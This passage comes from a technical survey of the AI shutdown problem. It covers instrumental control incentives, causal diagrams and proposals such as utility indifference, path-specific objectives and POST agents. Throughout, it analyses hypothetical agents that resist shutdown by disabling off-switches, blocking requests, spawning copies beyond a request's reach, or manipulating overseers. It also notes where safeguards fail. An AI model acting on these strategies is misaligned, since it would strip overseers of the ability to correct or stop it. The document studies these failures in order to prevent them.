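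Armstrong and Gorman apply the same idea to a mobile game whose AI chooses opponents for new players and earns reward when they buy things. A player who loses to a stronger opponent with a flashy, expensive mace comes to overrate the mace and buys one. To prevent this manipulation, the designers have the AI predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed, all else being equal.

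But seeing a mace in use also teaches the player how to fight with one. The ranking and the knowledge always change together, so the AI never sees a player who has learned to use a mace but still ranks the weapons as before. It therefore can't tell from its data whether purchases depend on the ranking or on the knowledge. If its model uses the knowledge, holding the ranking fixed makes no difference, and the AI continues to promote the mace. A few unusual players, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, might break the pattern, but the AI would then base its treatment of everyone on those few.

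An off-switch could have the same problem. Suppose the designers of the agent with $c=1$ calculate its reward as if the switch always behaved the way it does when the agent works. Working should then yield 6 and disabling 5, so the agent should work. But suppose a log records whether each run finished, and in training the log always matched the switch. If the agent's model predicts reward from the log, the agent expects 9 from disabling and 6 from working, so it disables the switch, just as it did before. In a diagram of this learned model, the decision affects both the switch and the log, but only the log affects the reward. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive over the switch, even though the agent disables it.

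In comments on the post, Everitt and colleagues agreed that an agent without a control incentive over a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and utility are statistically dependent. They maintained that the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals, and added "instrumental" to its name to distinguish those goals from side effects. Armstrong replied that the danger is greater, because the agent can learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

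The new name prevents readers from assuming that an agent with no incentive to control something has no influence on it, but it doesn't solve the learning problem. Although the theorem about paths is still correct, it applies to the agent only if the agent's model matches the designers' diagram, and training data may not ensure that match.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) distinguishes direct from indirect incentives. It describes an agent that plans using a model in which its stop button has no effect on its ability to act. The agent therefore has no direct incentive to stop people from pressing the button, but it may have an indirect one. If its goal is to produce paperclips, it might plan to threaten people into helping, and the threat will work better if they can't reach the button.

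This indirect incentive is not a side effect in Carey's sense. A diagram that included people's reactions would have a path from the decision to access to the button, then to people's compliance, and then to paperclips. The agent could therefore have an instrumental control incentive over access to the button, which a diagram without the people would not show. There is no such path for the agent that cuts the power. Holtman classes such cases separately, as damage to a safety mechanism caused by an unrelated incentive, and adds that errors in the learned model and random exploration can also cause such damage.

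Holtman prefers to say that these designs suppress an incentive rather than remove it, but argues that suppression is still useful. In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Holtman imagines a site that suggests five posts in a row to a user who leaves at the first one they don't click on. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but doing so makes them click on every later panda post. Five panda posts yield 2 clicks on average and five cat posts yield about 0.97, so a system that maximizes clicks shows pandas. A system that ignores how the first click changes the user's opinion calculates only about 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it shows cats.

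Holtman responds to the mace example by treating the player's knowledge the same way as their ranking, and then doing the same for any other variable that carries the effect. Each step weakens the AI's ability to maximize purchases. Holtman concedes that choosing opponents at random would be less cumbersome in practice. To apply this method to the off-switch, designers would have to find the log and every other trace of whether the agent kept running.

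### The Q-learner and its switch

The way the analyst draws the agent can also make intent disappear, just as it made the incentive disappear for the Q-learner described earlier, which picks the action with the highest estimated reward. Suppose the Q-learner has learned at $c=1$ that working is worth 6 and disabling the switch is worth 9. If the analyst treats only the part that picks the action as the agent, the diagram looks like the one for the agent that cuts the power to save energy.

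Carey, who credits the example to Paul Christiano, warns that the influence may still be finely tuned to the program's objective. The estimate for disabling is 9 only because disabling kept the program running during training. Both diagrams have an impact incentive on the switch, so this incentive doesn't depend on where the analyst draws the boundary, but it also doesn't distinguish the Q-learner from the agent that saves power. Carey considers deriving which variables are decisions from more basic assumptions about causal mechanisms, but finds that the answer still depends on which variables the analyst treats as mechanisms.

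Further training would separate the two. If engineers made the switch work whatever the program did, a Q-learner still in training would learn that disabling it yields only 5 on average and go back to working. The agent that saves power would continue to cut the circuit. But if the engineers froze the Q-learner's estimates before the trial, it would keep disabling its switch, so the behavioural test would show no intent.

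## Shutdown requests and decisions over several steps

So far in the running example, the background variable $B$ has stood for the human's instruction and every other reason for shutdown. This is adequate when the agent makes a single choice before anyone asks it to stop. But an agent that receives the instruction also has to choose how to respond, and its expectations about that later choice affect what it does earlier.

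Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a shutdown problem as a model with two decisions and a directed path

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U.$$

The agent first acts at $D_1$, which may influence the human's request $H$. It then chooses at $D_2$ whether to comply. $S$ is whether the agent shuts down, and $U$ is the human's utility, not the agent's. A model may contain other nodes and arrows. The problem has only two decisions, but it can describe any moment in a longer interaction, with $D_2$ as the current decision and $D_1$ as all the earlier ones.

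Carey and Everitt give the example of a future chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. It can shape the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, and if the user does ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

### Why the request and the shutdown are separate nodes

A request doesn't guarantee a shutdown, even if the agent complies. In Carey and Everitt's definition, $S=0$ means that the agent and any subagents have stopped. An agent that created a subagent at $D_1$ may be unable to bring about $S=0$ at $D_2$. Conversely, a human who pulls the plug on a robot causes $S=0$ whatever the robot chooses at $D_2$.

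A definition that considers only the final shutdown can also miss interference with the shutdown request. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting if it eventually reaches a shutdown state. The paper acknowledges that an agent could meet this definition even if it resisted for a while or improperly influenced the decision to shut it down.

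Other recent work also separates the two. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes shutting down on request from not trying to prevent requests, and requires these only in specified circumstances. It also lets the request take any form, instead of assuming a shutdown button. Nayebi gives an agent one utility term for waiting for the human's answer and another for keeping the switch usable.

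### An agent that can block the request

Suppose the agent can block the request at $D_1$, which reduces its utility by 1. If the agent doesn't block it, the human asks the agent to stop with probability 0.4. If the agent blocks it, no request arrives, so $H=1$. The agent then sees $H$ and chooses whether to stop or carry on. As before, the agent gets a utility of 10 from running to the end and 0 from shutdown.

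An agent that is free to carry on does best by ignoring the request. It gets 10 without blocking and 9 with blocking, so it has no reason to block. Its value of control over $H$ is zero, because no rule for setting the request would give it more than 10. This follows from the graph alone. $H$ provides no information about the reward, so the minimal reduction has no arrow from $H$ to $D_2$.

Now suppose the designers make the agent comply at $D_2$, so that it stops whenever $H=0$. The agent gets 6 if it leaves the request alone and 9 if it blocks the request, so it blocks. Compliance gives it this reason to block, because the request now works as an off-switch. If the agent could set $H$ directly, it would get 10, so its value of control over $H$ is 1. It also has an instrumental control incentive over $H$ at $D_1$, because if it chose to block but the request still arrived as it would without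 the block, it would get 5 instead of 9. These values are the same as for the agent with $c=1$ in the original example.

A third agent also complies at $D_2$ and can't block the request, but it can launch a copy of itself that the request doesn't reach. Launching the copy lowers the agent's utility by 1. The agent launches it and gets 9.

| | Free to ignore $H$ | Complies, can block | Complies, can launch a copy |
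|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected utility | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Value of control over $H$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of control over $S$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Incentive over $H$ at $D_1$ | no | yes | no |
| Incentive over $S$ at $D_1$ | no | yes | yes |
| Incentive over $S$ at $D_2$ | yes | not a decision | not a decision |

An overseer who checked only for an incentive to control the request would miss both the agent that ignores the request and the agent that launches a copy. Checking only $S$ would identify all three agents, but wouldn't show whether to protect the request, the agent's response to it, or the link between that response and the actual shutdown.

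Experiments with simple learning programs show a similar pattern. In the off-switch environment of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and has a 50 per cent chance of being stopped at one square on the way. It can prevent this by stepping on a button, but doing so makes its path longer. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on a version of this task in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly learned not to press the button, while Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to press it.

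The difference comes from how each algorithm evaluates later steps. Q-learning evaluates an action as if the agent will take its best action at the next step, even if a supervisor overrides it. In the blocking example, this amounts to comparing 10 with 9, so a Q-learner wouldn't block. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken after any override, which amounts to comparing 6 with 9. The evolution strategy compares the total rewards of whole policies, so it also accounts for overrides.

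*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed Q-learning's behaviour to its being "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about a policy other than the one it is following. Langlois and Everitt show that this property does not determine whether an algorithm ignores overrides, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and also ignores them. They suggest that designers could deliberately choose algorithms with this blind spot, but it also keeps an agent from learning to avoid damage to itself.

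### Incentives with more than one decision

The definition of an instrumental control incentive assumes a single decision. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply it to several decisions. The first holds the policy at every other decision fixed. The second treats the agent's whole plan as one large decision, which loses information about where an incentive arises. In the blocking example, the second method would show that the free agent has an incentive over $S$, but not that the incentive arises at $D_2$.

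Carey takes the first approach, which is to choose a policy for the whole problem, keep its rules for every decision except one, and check whether the incentive is present at the remaining decision. The answer can depend on which policy is chosen, so Carey defines four kinds of incentive. An "A" in the name means that the incentive is present for all the policies considered, and an "E" means that it is present for at least one. "Optimal" means that only optimal policies are considered, and "pre-optimal" allows any policy.

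Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9, 9. The agent chooses the two digits in order and gets a utility of 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. Every optimal policy chooses 9 first, and the second digit then determines whether the lock opens. The agent therefore has an A-optimal incentive over the second digit. This incentive isn't A-pre-optimal, because if the agent chooses 8 first, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

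The same classification applies to the incentive over $H$ at $D_1$. The table includes one variant of the blocking example with no penalty for blocking, and another with a penalty of 1 for blocking and a penalty of 12 if the agent continues after a request to stop.

| Kind of incentive | Present under | Lock | Blocking costs 1 | Blocking is free | Fine of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | every policy | no | no | no | no |
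| A-optimal | every optimal policy | yes | no | no | yes |
| E-optimal | some optimal policy | yes | no | yes | yes |
| E-pre-optimal | some policy | yes | yes | yes | yes |

When blocking carries a penalty of 1, the only optimal policy is to let the request through and ignore it. The incentive over $H$ appears only if the agent follows a suboptimal rule at $D_2$, such as complying, so it is only E-pre-optimal. When blocking carries no penalty, it is also optimal to block the request and comply with whatever arrives. The incentive is present under that policy but not when the agent ignores $H$, so it is E-optimal.

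With the fine, every optimal policy blocks the request, because blocking yields 9, complying without blocking yields 6, and ignoring the request without blocking yields 5.2. A smaller fine can be enough to make the agent block requests but not enough to make it obey them. With a fine of 5, ignoring the request would yield 8, so the agent would still block. If it did receive a request, it would not comply, because carrying on would be worth 5 and stopping would be worth 0.

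Each "yes" in the table implies a "yes" in every row below it. An incentive present under every policy is present under every optimal policy, therefore under at least one optimal policy, and so under at least one policy. Ruling out an E-pre-optimal incentive therefore rules out all four kinds.

Carey proves that one can treat every decision except the one of interest as a chance node and apply the ordinary single-decision criterion. If the graph fails the criterion, none of the four incentives is present. The test works because a chance node can follow any rule that an agent might have followed at that decision, so if no rule for the chance node could create an incentive, no policy could either.

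In the blocking example, no path leads from $D_2$ to $H$, so the agent can't have an incentive to control the request by the time it decides whether to comply. The test doesn't rule out an incentive at $D_1$, because there is a path $D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to$ reward. Designers could break this path by hiding the request from the agent, which would remove the motive to block it, but then the agent couldn't comply with it.

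The policies relevant to an overseer depend on why the agent complies. If the agent chooses to comply, the relevant policies are its optimal ones, and under these it has no reason to block at a blocking cost of 1. If training or hardware makes it comply regardless of its utility, an analysis limited to optimal policies misses its motive to block. It is then better to draw $D_2$ as a chance node whose rule is to comply, because the resulting single-decision model does show the incentive over $H$.

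### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt propose three conditions that together make an agent "shutdown instructable":

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down if asked, $P_\pi(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever they would expect to be better off with it. Formally, $H=0$ whenever $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0} - U \mid \mathbf{pa}^H] > 0$, where $\mathbf{pa}^H$ is the information the human has.
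- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would do no harm on average, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$, where 0 is a neutral level of utility for the human.

To see why all three are necessary, suppose running the agent is worth 5 to the human in normal conditions and −10 in dangerous ones, which occur with probability 0.4. Shutdown is worth 0, and the human recognizes danger when it occurs and asks for shutdown. If the agent complies and doesn't interfere, the human's expected utility is $0.6 \times 5 = 3$.

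An agent that blocks the request reduces this to $3 - 4 = -1$. It can still be obedient, because obedience concerns what would happen if someone forced the request through, and this agent would then stop. Vigilance fails, however, because no request is made in dangerous conditions. The agent that launches a copy preserves vigilance but isn't obedient, because the copy keeps running after the request.

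Caution rules out a different strategy, in which the agent makes itself indispensable. Suppose the agent arranges for its shutdown to give the human a utility of −20. Even in dangerous conditions, where letting the agent run gives −10, the human then has no reason to ask for shutdown. The human's expected utility is again −1, even if the agent is obedient and the human is vigilant.

When all three conditions hold, the human's expected utility can't be negative. The proof has three steps.

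1. Consider the situations in which the human would expect to be better off with shutdown. By vigilance they ask for it, and by obedience they get it, so their utility is what shutdown provides.
2. In all other situations, letting the agent proceed is at least as good for the human, in expectation, as shutdown.
3. Averaging over both gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{S=0}]$, and caution makes the right-hand side at least 0.

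The converse is false, as the chatbot example shows. Suppose continuing the conversation is equally likely to give the user a utility of 1 or −1, and stopping it gives 0. The user asks for what is good for them unless they are manipulated, in which case they ask for the opposite.

| Chatbot's policy | User's expected utility |
|---|---|
| don't manipulate, obey | 0.5 |
| manipulate, obey | −0.5 |
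| always carry on | 0 |
| manipulate, do the opposite of what the user asks | 0.5 |

The last policy is as good for the user as honest obedience, but it is neither obedient nor respectful of the request. It works only while the chatbot is right about what the user wants. If the user came to care simply about being obeyed, it would leave them worse off than shutdown would. Carey and Everitt call a policy non-obstructive if it remains at least as good as shutdown after such changes in the human's values and behaviour. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

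In a related result, Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, and still have negative expected utility for the human. An agent can also be beneficial without being corrigible. In the example with dangerous conditions, an agent that would neither block nor disobey a request to stop still gives an inattentive human a utility of −1 if the human never makes one.

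These conditions are hard to use directly as instructions for building an agent. Vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could have the agent maximize it instead. Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for a simple machine, but it may be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and ineffective for one that has passed its work to other agents.

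### Why the definition concerns behaviour

Shutdown instructability doesn't depend on why the agent doesn't interfere with the shutdown request. The 2015 definition of corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues does depend on the agent's aims, since it rules out any attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers. Carey and Everitt accept that definitions based on intent have some intuitive appeal, but they chose a behavioural one because it is easier to test, requires no access to the agent's internals, and doesn't assume that the agent maximizes utility. Shutdown instructability also depends on the particular human, since the same agent may be safe with an attentive overseer and unsafe with a careless one.

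The blocking example also supports this choice. If the penalty for blocking is 5 instead of 1, the compliant agent doesn't block, but like the agent with $c=6$ it still has an instrumental control incentive, in this case over $H$. If the definition of safety ruled out this incentive, the agent would count as unsafe even though it behaves safely.

It would also accept some agents that behave unsafely. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that does better by manipulating its operator even when the operator's instruction is held fixed. Indifference methods, which remove an agent's incentive to influence its instructions, don't prevent this manipulation. The agent obeys every instruction it receives, but the manipulated operator sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want, and their expected utility is −1/4.

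The behavioural definition has gaps too, because it permits manipulation that brings large enough benefits. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it if the overall result was good. The definition also doesn't show how easily safe behaviour could change. When blocking costs 5, the compliant agent can satisfy all three conditions, but it would start blocking if the cost fell below 4. The instrumental control incentive indicates that this risk exists, and the numbers show how far the cost would have to fall. For an overseer, the behavioural conditions are therefore the better test of whether an agent is safe now, while the incentive is more useful for anticipating how that could change.

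### When other policies adapt

Holding the other decisions fixed is reasonable if nothing would change them. Everitt and colleagues question this assumption because the incentive measures concern hypothetical changes to the environment, and policies often adapt to such changes. The agent's value of control over $H$ is 1 if it must comply at $D_2$, but 0 if it can revise that rule. The problem is more serious when the adapting policy belongs to a different part of the system.

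Their example is an actor–critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic scores each available action, and the actor picks the action with the highest score. The critic's objective is to match its scores to the rewards that the actions produce. The actor's utility is the score, which depends on the action and the critic but not on what later happens in the world. Like the action-picking part of the Q-learner described earlier, the actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive over anything in the world, yet it chooses actions as if it were trying to obtain reward.

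Suppose such a system faces the blocking problem and must comply at $D_2$. The critic learns to score blocking at 9 and not blocking at 6, so the actor blocks. In the actor's diagram, the request is irrelevant to its utility. But if engineers permanently made blocking ineffective, the critic would lower its score for blocking to 5 and the actor would stop blocking. An analysis that holds the critic fixed can't detect this change, because the scores would stay at 9 and 6.

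In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) add nodes to the diagram for the rules that set the variables' values. An arrow from one of these nodes to another means that a lasting change to the first rule would change the second. For example, a mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will learn to go left if someone starts putting the cheese there, so an arrow runs from the rule for placing the cheese to the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. In the actor–critic system, a change in how the world responds to actions alters the critic's rule, which alters the actor's.

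The ordinary graphical criteria can therefore be trusted when only the rules at the decisions adapt. This condition can fail even when the diagram has only one agent. Kenton and colleagues return to the proposal to reward a post-recommending system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user. The diagram shows no incentive to influence users' opinions. But if designers build the model from past clicks, a change in how posts affect opinions will change the model's predictions, and then the system's recommendations. The system is then adapting to its influence on users, which they regard as a sign of goal-directed influence.

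For the actor–critic system, they suggest either developing an incentive concept for several agents or drawing a less detailed diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent. The less detailed diagram shows the expected incentive, as the diagram of the whole Q-learner did. The same approach would reveal the incentive over the request in the blocking problem. To use it, the analyst has to recognize that the two components work as a unit. Kenton and colleagues propose testing whether they do by changing how the world works and seeing which components adapt.

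The human overseer may also adapt, but Carey and Everitt treat $H$ as a chance node, which means the human follows a fixed rule. Carey warns that if another party observes and responds to an agent's policy, incentives may arise that the single-agent criteria would rule out. Suppose an overseer inspects the agent's rule for $D_2$ and refuses to run any agent that would ignore a request, so such an agent gets 0. The agent that was free to ignore requests now does best by adopting a rule of complying and then blocking the request, which yields 9. Its value of control over $H$ rises from 0 to 1, although the original graph implied it had to be 0. To remove the motive to block, the overseer would also have to inspect the agent's rule for $D_1$.

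## How design proposals change each measure

Designers can try to leave an agent with no reason to interfere with shutdown, instead of inspecting every rule it might adopt. The simplest way is to put the switch out of reach. This removes the arrow from the decision to the switch, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive, whatever its utilities are. But its value of control is still 4, so it would use any new route to the switch if doing so lost it less than 4 units of utility. Putting the switch out of reach therefore protects it only if the designers have thought of every route to it. The other proposals change what the agent is trying to achieve or how it plans.

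### Utility indifference

Utility indifference pays the agent for being shut down, and sets the payment so that the agent does equally well either way. Carey and Everitt write it as an algorithm with two utility functions. The normal one, $R^N$, describes the agent's task. The shutdown one, $R^S$, applies when the human asks the agent to stop, and might be 0 if the agent stops and $-k$ if it doesn't. For each rule $\pi_1$ that the agent might follow at its first decision, the payment is

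$$f(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0],$$

where both expectations assume that the agent will respond to the request in the best way still open to it. The agent then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H R^N + (1-H)(R^S + f(\pi_1))\big].$$

The last line of the published algorithm adds $f$ to $R^N$, but the terms cancel only if $f$ is added to $R^S$. After a request, the agent then expects $R^S$ plus $f$, which comes to $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$. It expects the same amount if no request arrives, so at its first decision it acts as if it were certain that nobody will ask it to stop.

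The agent from the previous section complies with requests but can block them, which lowers its utility by 1. The payment is defined only if a request is possible under every policy, so this example assumes that blocking occasionally fails. If the agent leaves the request alone, the payment is 10, and it gets 10 whether or not the request arrives. If it blocks, it gets 9, so it leaves the request alone. Its value of control over $H$ is zero, because no rule for setting the request would give it more than 10. It also has no instrumental control incentive over $H$, because changing the request would leave its utility at 10. After a request, it has an incentive over the shutdown itself, but that incentive favours stopping, because carrying on would lower its utility by $k$.

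Both measures are zero only if the payment is exactly right. With a payment of 8, the agent gets 9.2 by leaving the request alone, so its value of control is 0.8 and it again has an instrumental control incentive. The agent's behaviour is less sensitive to the payment than the two measures are, because it blocks the request only if the payment falls below 7.5. A payment that is too high can give the agent a reason to provoke requests. If it could provoke one at a cost of 1, it would do so once the payment exceeded about 11.7.

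A correct payment causes other problems, because the agent doesn't prepare for a request. Carey and Everitt list three failures, which go back to the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. The agent has no reason to maintain equipment that only shutdown uses, to ensure it receives the correct instruction, or to avoid building other agents that won't stop. Suppose the upkeep of some part of the shutdown mechanism reduces the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent plans as if no request will come, so it compares 9.9 with upkeep to 10 without it and lets the part break.

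Raising the penalty for failing to stop doesn't help. If $k$ is 100 and the part is broken, $R^S$ is −100 after a request, so the payment rises from 10 to 110 and the agent still ends up with 10. The penalty affects how the agent responds to a request, but the payment cancels any penalty that the agent's earlier choices have made unavoidable.

Carey and Everitt's guarantee for utility indifference therefore has to assume that the agent's pursuit of its normal task leaves it able to obey and the human vigilant, and that shutdown does no harm. Even then, the guarantee covers only requests that occur under the agent's policy, not those that would never have arrived unless someone forced them through.

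### Causal indifference and path-specific objectives

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the agent plan for both instructions while ignoring its own influence on which one it will receive. In Carey and Everitt's version, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid do(H=0)].$$

The agent that can block requests gets 10 by leaving the request alone and 9 by blocking it, so it doesn't block. It also maintains the shutdown mechanism, because this gives it 9.9, whereas letting the part break would give it $10 - 100 = -90$. For the same reason, it won't build a copy that ignores requests, even if the copy would increase its normal utility from 10 to 12. The guarantees for causal indifference and utility indifference both assume that the agent's plan leaves the human vigilant and that shutdown does no harm. The guarantee for causal indifference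 also assumes that some obedient policy exists, whereas the one for utility indifference assumes that the agent will still be able to obey after pursuing its normal task. Causal indifference's guarantee also covers requests that would never arrive by themselves.

Replacing the condition $H=1$ with the intervention $do(H=1)$ also changes what the agent believes about the world. Suppose the human asks the agent to stop exactly when conditions are dangerous, which happens with probability 0.4. An agent using utility indifference plans for the case where no request arrives, and so assumes there is no danger. It would skip a precaution that lowers utility by 1 but prevents a loss of 5 in dangerous conditions. Under the intervention, the agent still assigns danger a probability of 0.4, so it takes the precaution, which prevents an average loss of 2.

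In the agent's planning model, no arrow leads from its first decision to the request. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive over $H$, but it can still have positive value of control. Suppose the model gives no request a probability of 0.6 and a request 0.4, instead of weighting them equally. The agent expects 6, and would expect 10 if it could ensure that no request arrived, so its value of control is 4. This is the same value as for the switch in the locked room, but here learning a new way to block the request wouldn't give the agent a motive to use it, because its planning model would ignore that effect too.

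The value of control, 4, also depends on an arbitrary choice of what constant to add to $R^S$. Adding 10 would make a request just as good as no request and reduce the value of control to zero. The agent's choices would not change, because it treats the chance of a request as fixed.

Causal indifference is a special case of the path-specific objectives that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use to protect what they call delicate state. This is any part of the world for which it is hard to write a good reward and easy for deliberate action to do harm, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent chooses an action $a$ to maximize

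$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\bar a},\, a}],$$

which is its utility if the delicate state $Z$ were as it would have been under some default action $\bar a$. The test for an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual. A path-specific objective turns it into the quantity the agent maximizes.

If the default for the off-switch is to work, working scores 6 and disabling the switch scores $6-c$, so the agent works when $c$ is above zero and is indifferent when $c=0$. Farquhar and colleagues point out that incentives should be checked on the graph of the objective the agent has been trained to maximize, and this graph has no path from the decision to the switch. The agent would still score 10 instead of 6 if someone fixed the switch to "on", so its value of control is 4.

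Such an agent ignores the benefit of changing the switch but doesn't try to preserve it, so it may still interfere with the switch incidentally. One agent from an earlier section could either sit idle for a utility of 0 or disable its switch and then work. With idling as the default, disabling the switch and working scores 5, because the score is calculated as if the agent did the work with a functioning switch. The agent therefore disables its switch, as it would have without the new objective.

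Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. An off-switch under a hard cover may be stable, but one that shares a power supply with equipment the agent wants to turn off is not. One example of ordinary behaviour that harms a state is enough to show that it is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem.

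Designers cannot identify the path-specific effects in Farquhar and colleagues' general model by experiment, except for effects over a single time step, so they have to calculate the others from a causal model they trust.

Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the overseer well informed. If reporting a fault lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 and affects only whether the overseer requests shutdown, the agent will not report it. An agent may also manipulate the overseer for reasons unrelated to the shutdown request (see the previous section).

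### Agents without preferences about how long they run

The proposals so far give the agent a single utility function and adjust it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that no single utility function can describe. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it never prefers a shorter trajectory to a longer one or the reverse.

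Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose the agent prefers the short trajectory $s_1$ to the short trajectory $s_2$, and has no preference between either of them and a long trajectory $l$. If having no preference meant being indifferent, a utility function $u$ would need $u(l) = u(s_1)$ and $u(l) = u(s_2)$, which contradicts $u(s_1) > u(s_2)$. Preferences under POST are incomplete in this way, so POST avoids the earlier result that an agent with complete preferences will rarely be indifferent between a short life and a long one.

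Value of control therefore doesn't apply directly to a POST agent. It is the difference between two expected utilities, and in the off-switch example both average over runs that end early and runs that don't. For a POST agent, the 10 for running to the end and the 0 for being shut down are on separate scales. Adding 100 to the value of every long trajectory wouldn't change any of the agent's preferences, but it would raise the calculated value of control from 4 to 44 for a switch the agent can't reach. The instrumental control incentive also compares two expected utilities, so it has the same problem.

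Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply "Neutrality+", which means that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. Suppose the agent in the off-switch example gives early shutdown a fixed weight of 0.4, and a disabled switch occasionally still shuts the agent down, so that both lengths are always possible. Working is then worth 6, and disabling the switch is worth $0.6(10-c) + 0.4(-c) = 6-c$. The path-specific objective produced the same scores. The agent works for any positive $c$, and changing the weights would not affect this choice.

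*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* states a simpler condition called Neutrality, under which the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between trajectory lengths. Decision analysts define value of control as the highest fee a decision-maker would pay a wizard for that control, so a neutral agent's value of control over its off-switch is zero. But the agent could still disable the switch when it loses nothing by doing so.

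Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents in simple gridworlds with a reward that shrinks as the agent repeatedly chooses the same trajectory length. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes, later work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues extends the method to deep reinforcement learning. It scores an agent's policy $\pi$ on two quantities:

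$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_l \Pr(L=l \mid \pi)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l \mid \pi),$$

$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_l \Pr(L=l \mid \pi)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C \mid L=l]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_l}[C \mid L=l]}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the trajectory, $C$ is the number of coins the agent collects, and $\pi^*_l$ is a policy that collects as many coins as possible in a trajectory of length $l$. Neutrality is highest when all lengths are equally likely, and usefulness when the agent collects as many coins as it can at each length. Cullen and colleagues' agents came close to the maximum on both.

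*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that these agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before shutdown, or two if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An agent that always presses the button collects 2 coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. If pressing the button yielded 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. The paper compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes whether or not they go to jail, but ignores how not paying affects the chance of jail.

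The objection is correct about the coins, but whether the loss matters depends on why the run might end early. If the human is about to stop the agent, the design is meant to make the agent ignore the chance to delay this. The loss is more serious if the agent also ignores chances to prevent its own accidental breakdown. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, raises a different worry, that such an agent would treat even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed.

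### Uncertainty about the objective

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. The agent can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off-switch. The action is worth $U_a$ to the human, and shutdown is worth 0.

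Suppose the action is worth 10 or −10 with equal probability, and a rational human knows which. Acting immediately yields 0 on average, and switching off yields 0 as well. If the agent waits, the human allows the action only when it is worth 10, so waiting yields 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the agent's incentive to wait as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\},$$

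where $\pi^H(U_a)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U_a$. Here $\Delta$ is 5. They prove that it is never negative if the human is rational, and is positive whenever the agent thinks that the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the agent free information about what the human wants.

The agent's value of control over the switch is zero, because the switch already stops the agent exactly when it should be stopped. The agent does have an instrumental control incentive over the switch. If the agent waited but the switch behaved as it does when the agent bypasses the human, the action would always go ahead and the agent would get 0 instead of 5. This incentive protects the switch, because waiting benefits the agent by leaving the human able to use the switch.

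The result depends on the human's response carrying information. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the better of acting and switching off. In the original off-switch example, shutdown is likewise unrelated to whether the agent's work is worth doing.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, and the agent thinks the action is good with probability $r$. Waiting yields $10(r-e)$ and acting yields $10(2r-1)$, so the agent prefers waiting to acting when

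$$e < 1-r.$$

The agent defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the agent would be by acting. At $r=0.5$, it defers at any human error rate below one half. At $r=0.8$, it waits if the human errs 10 per cent of the time, because waiting yields 7 and acting yields 6. If the human errs 30 per cent of the time, waiting yields 5, so the agent bypasses the human.

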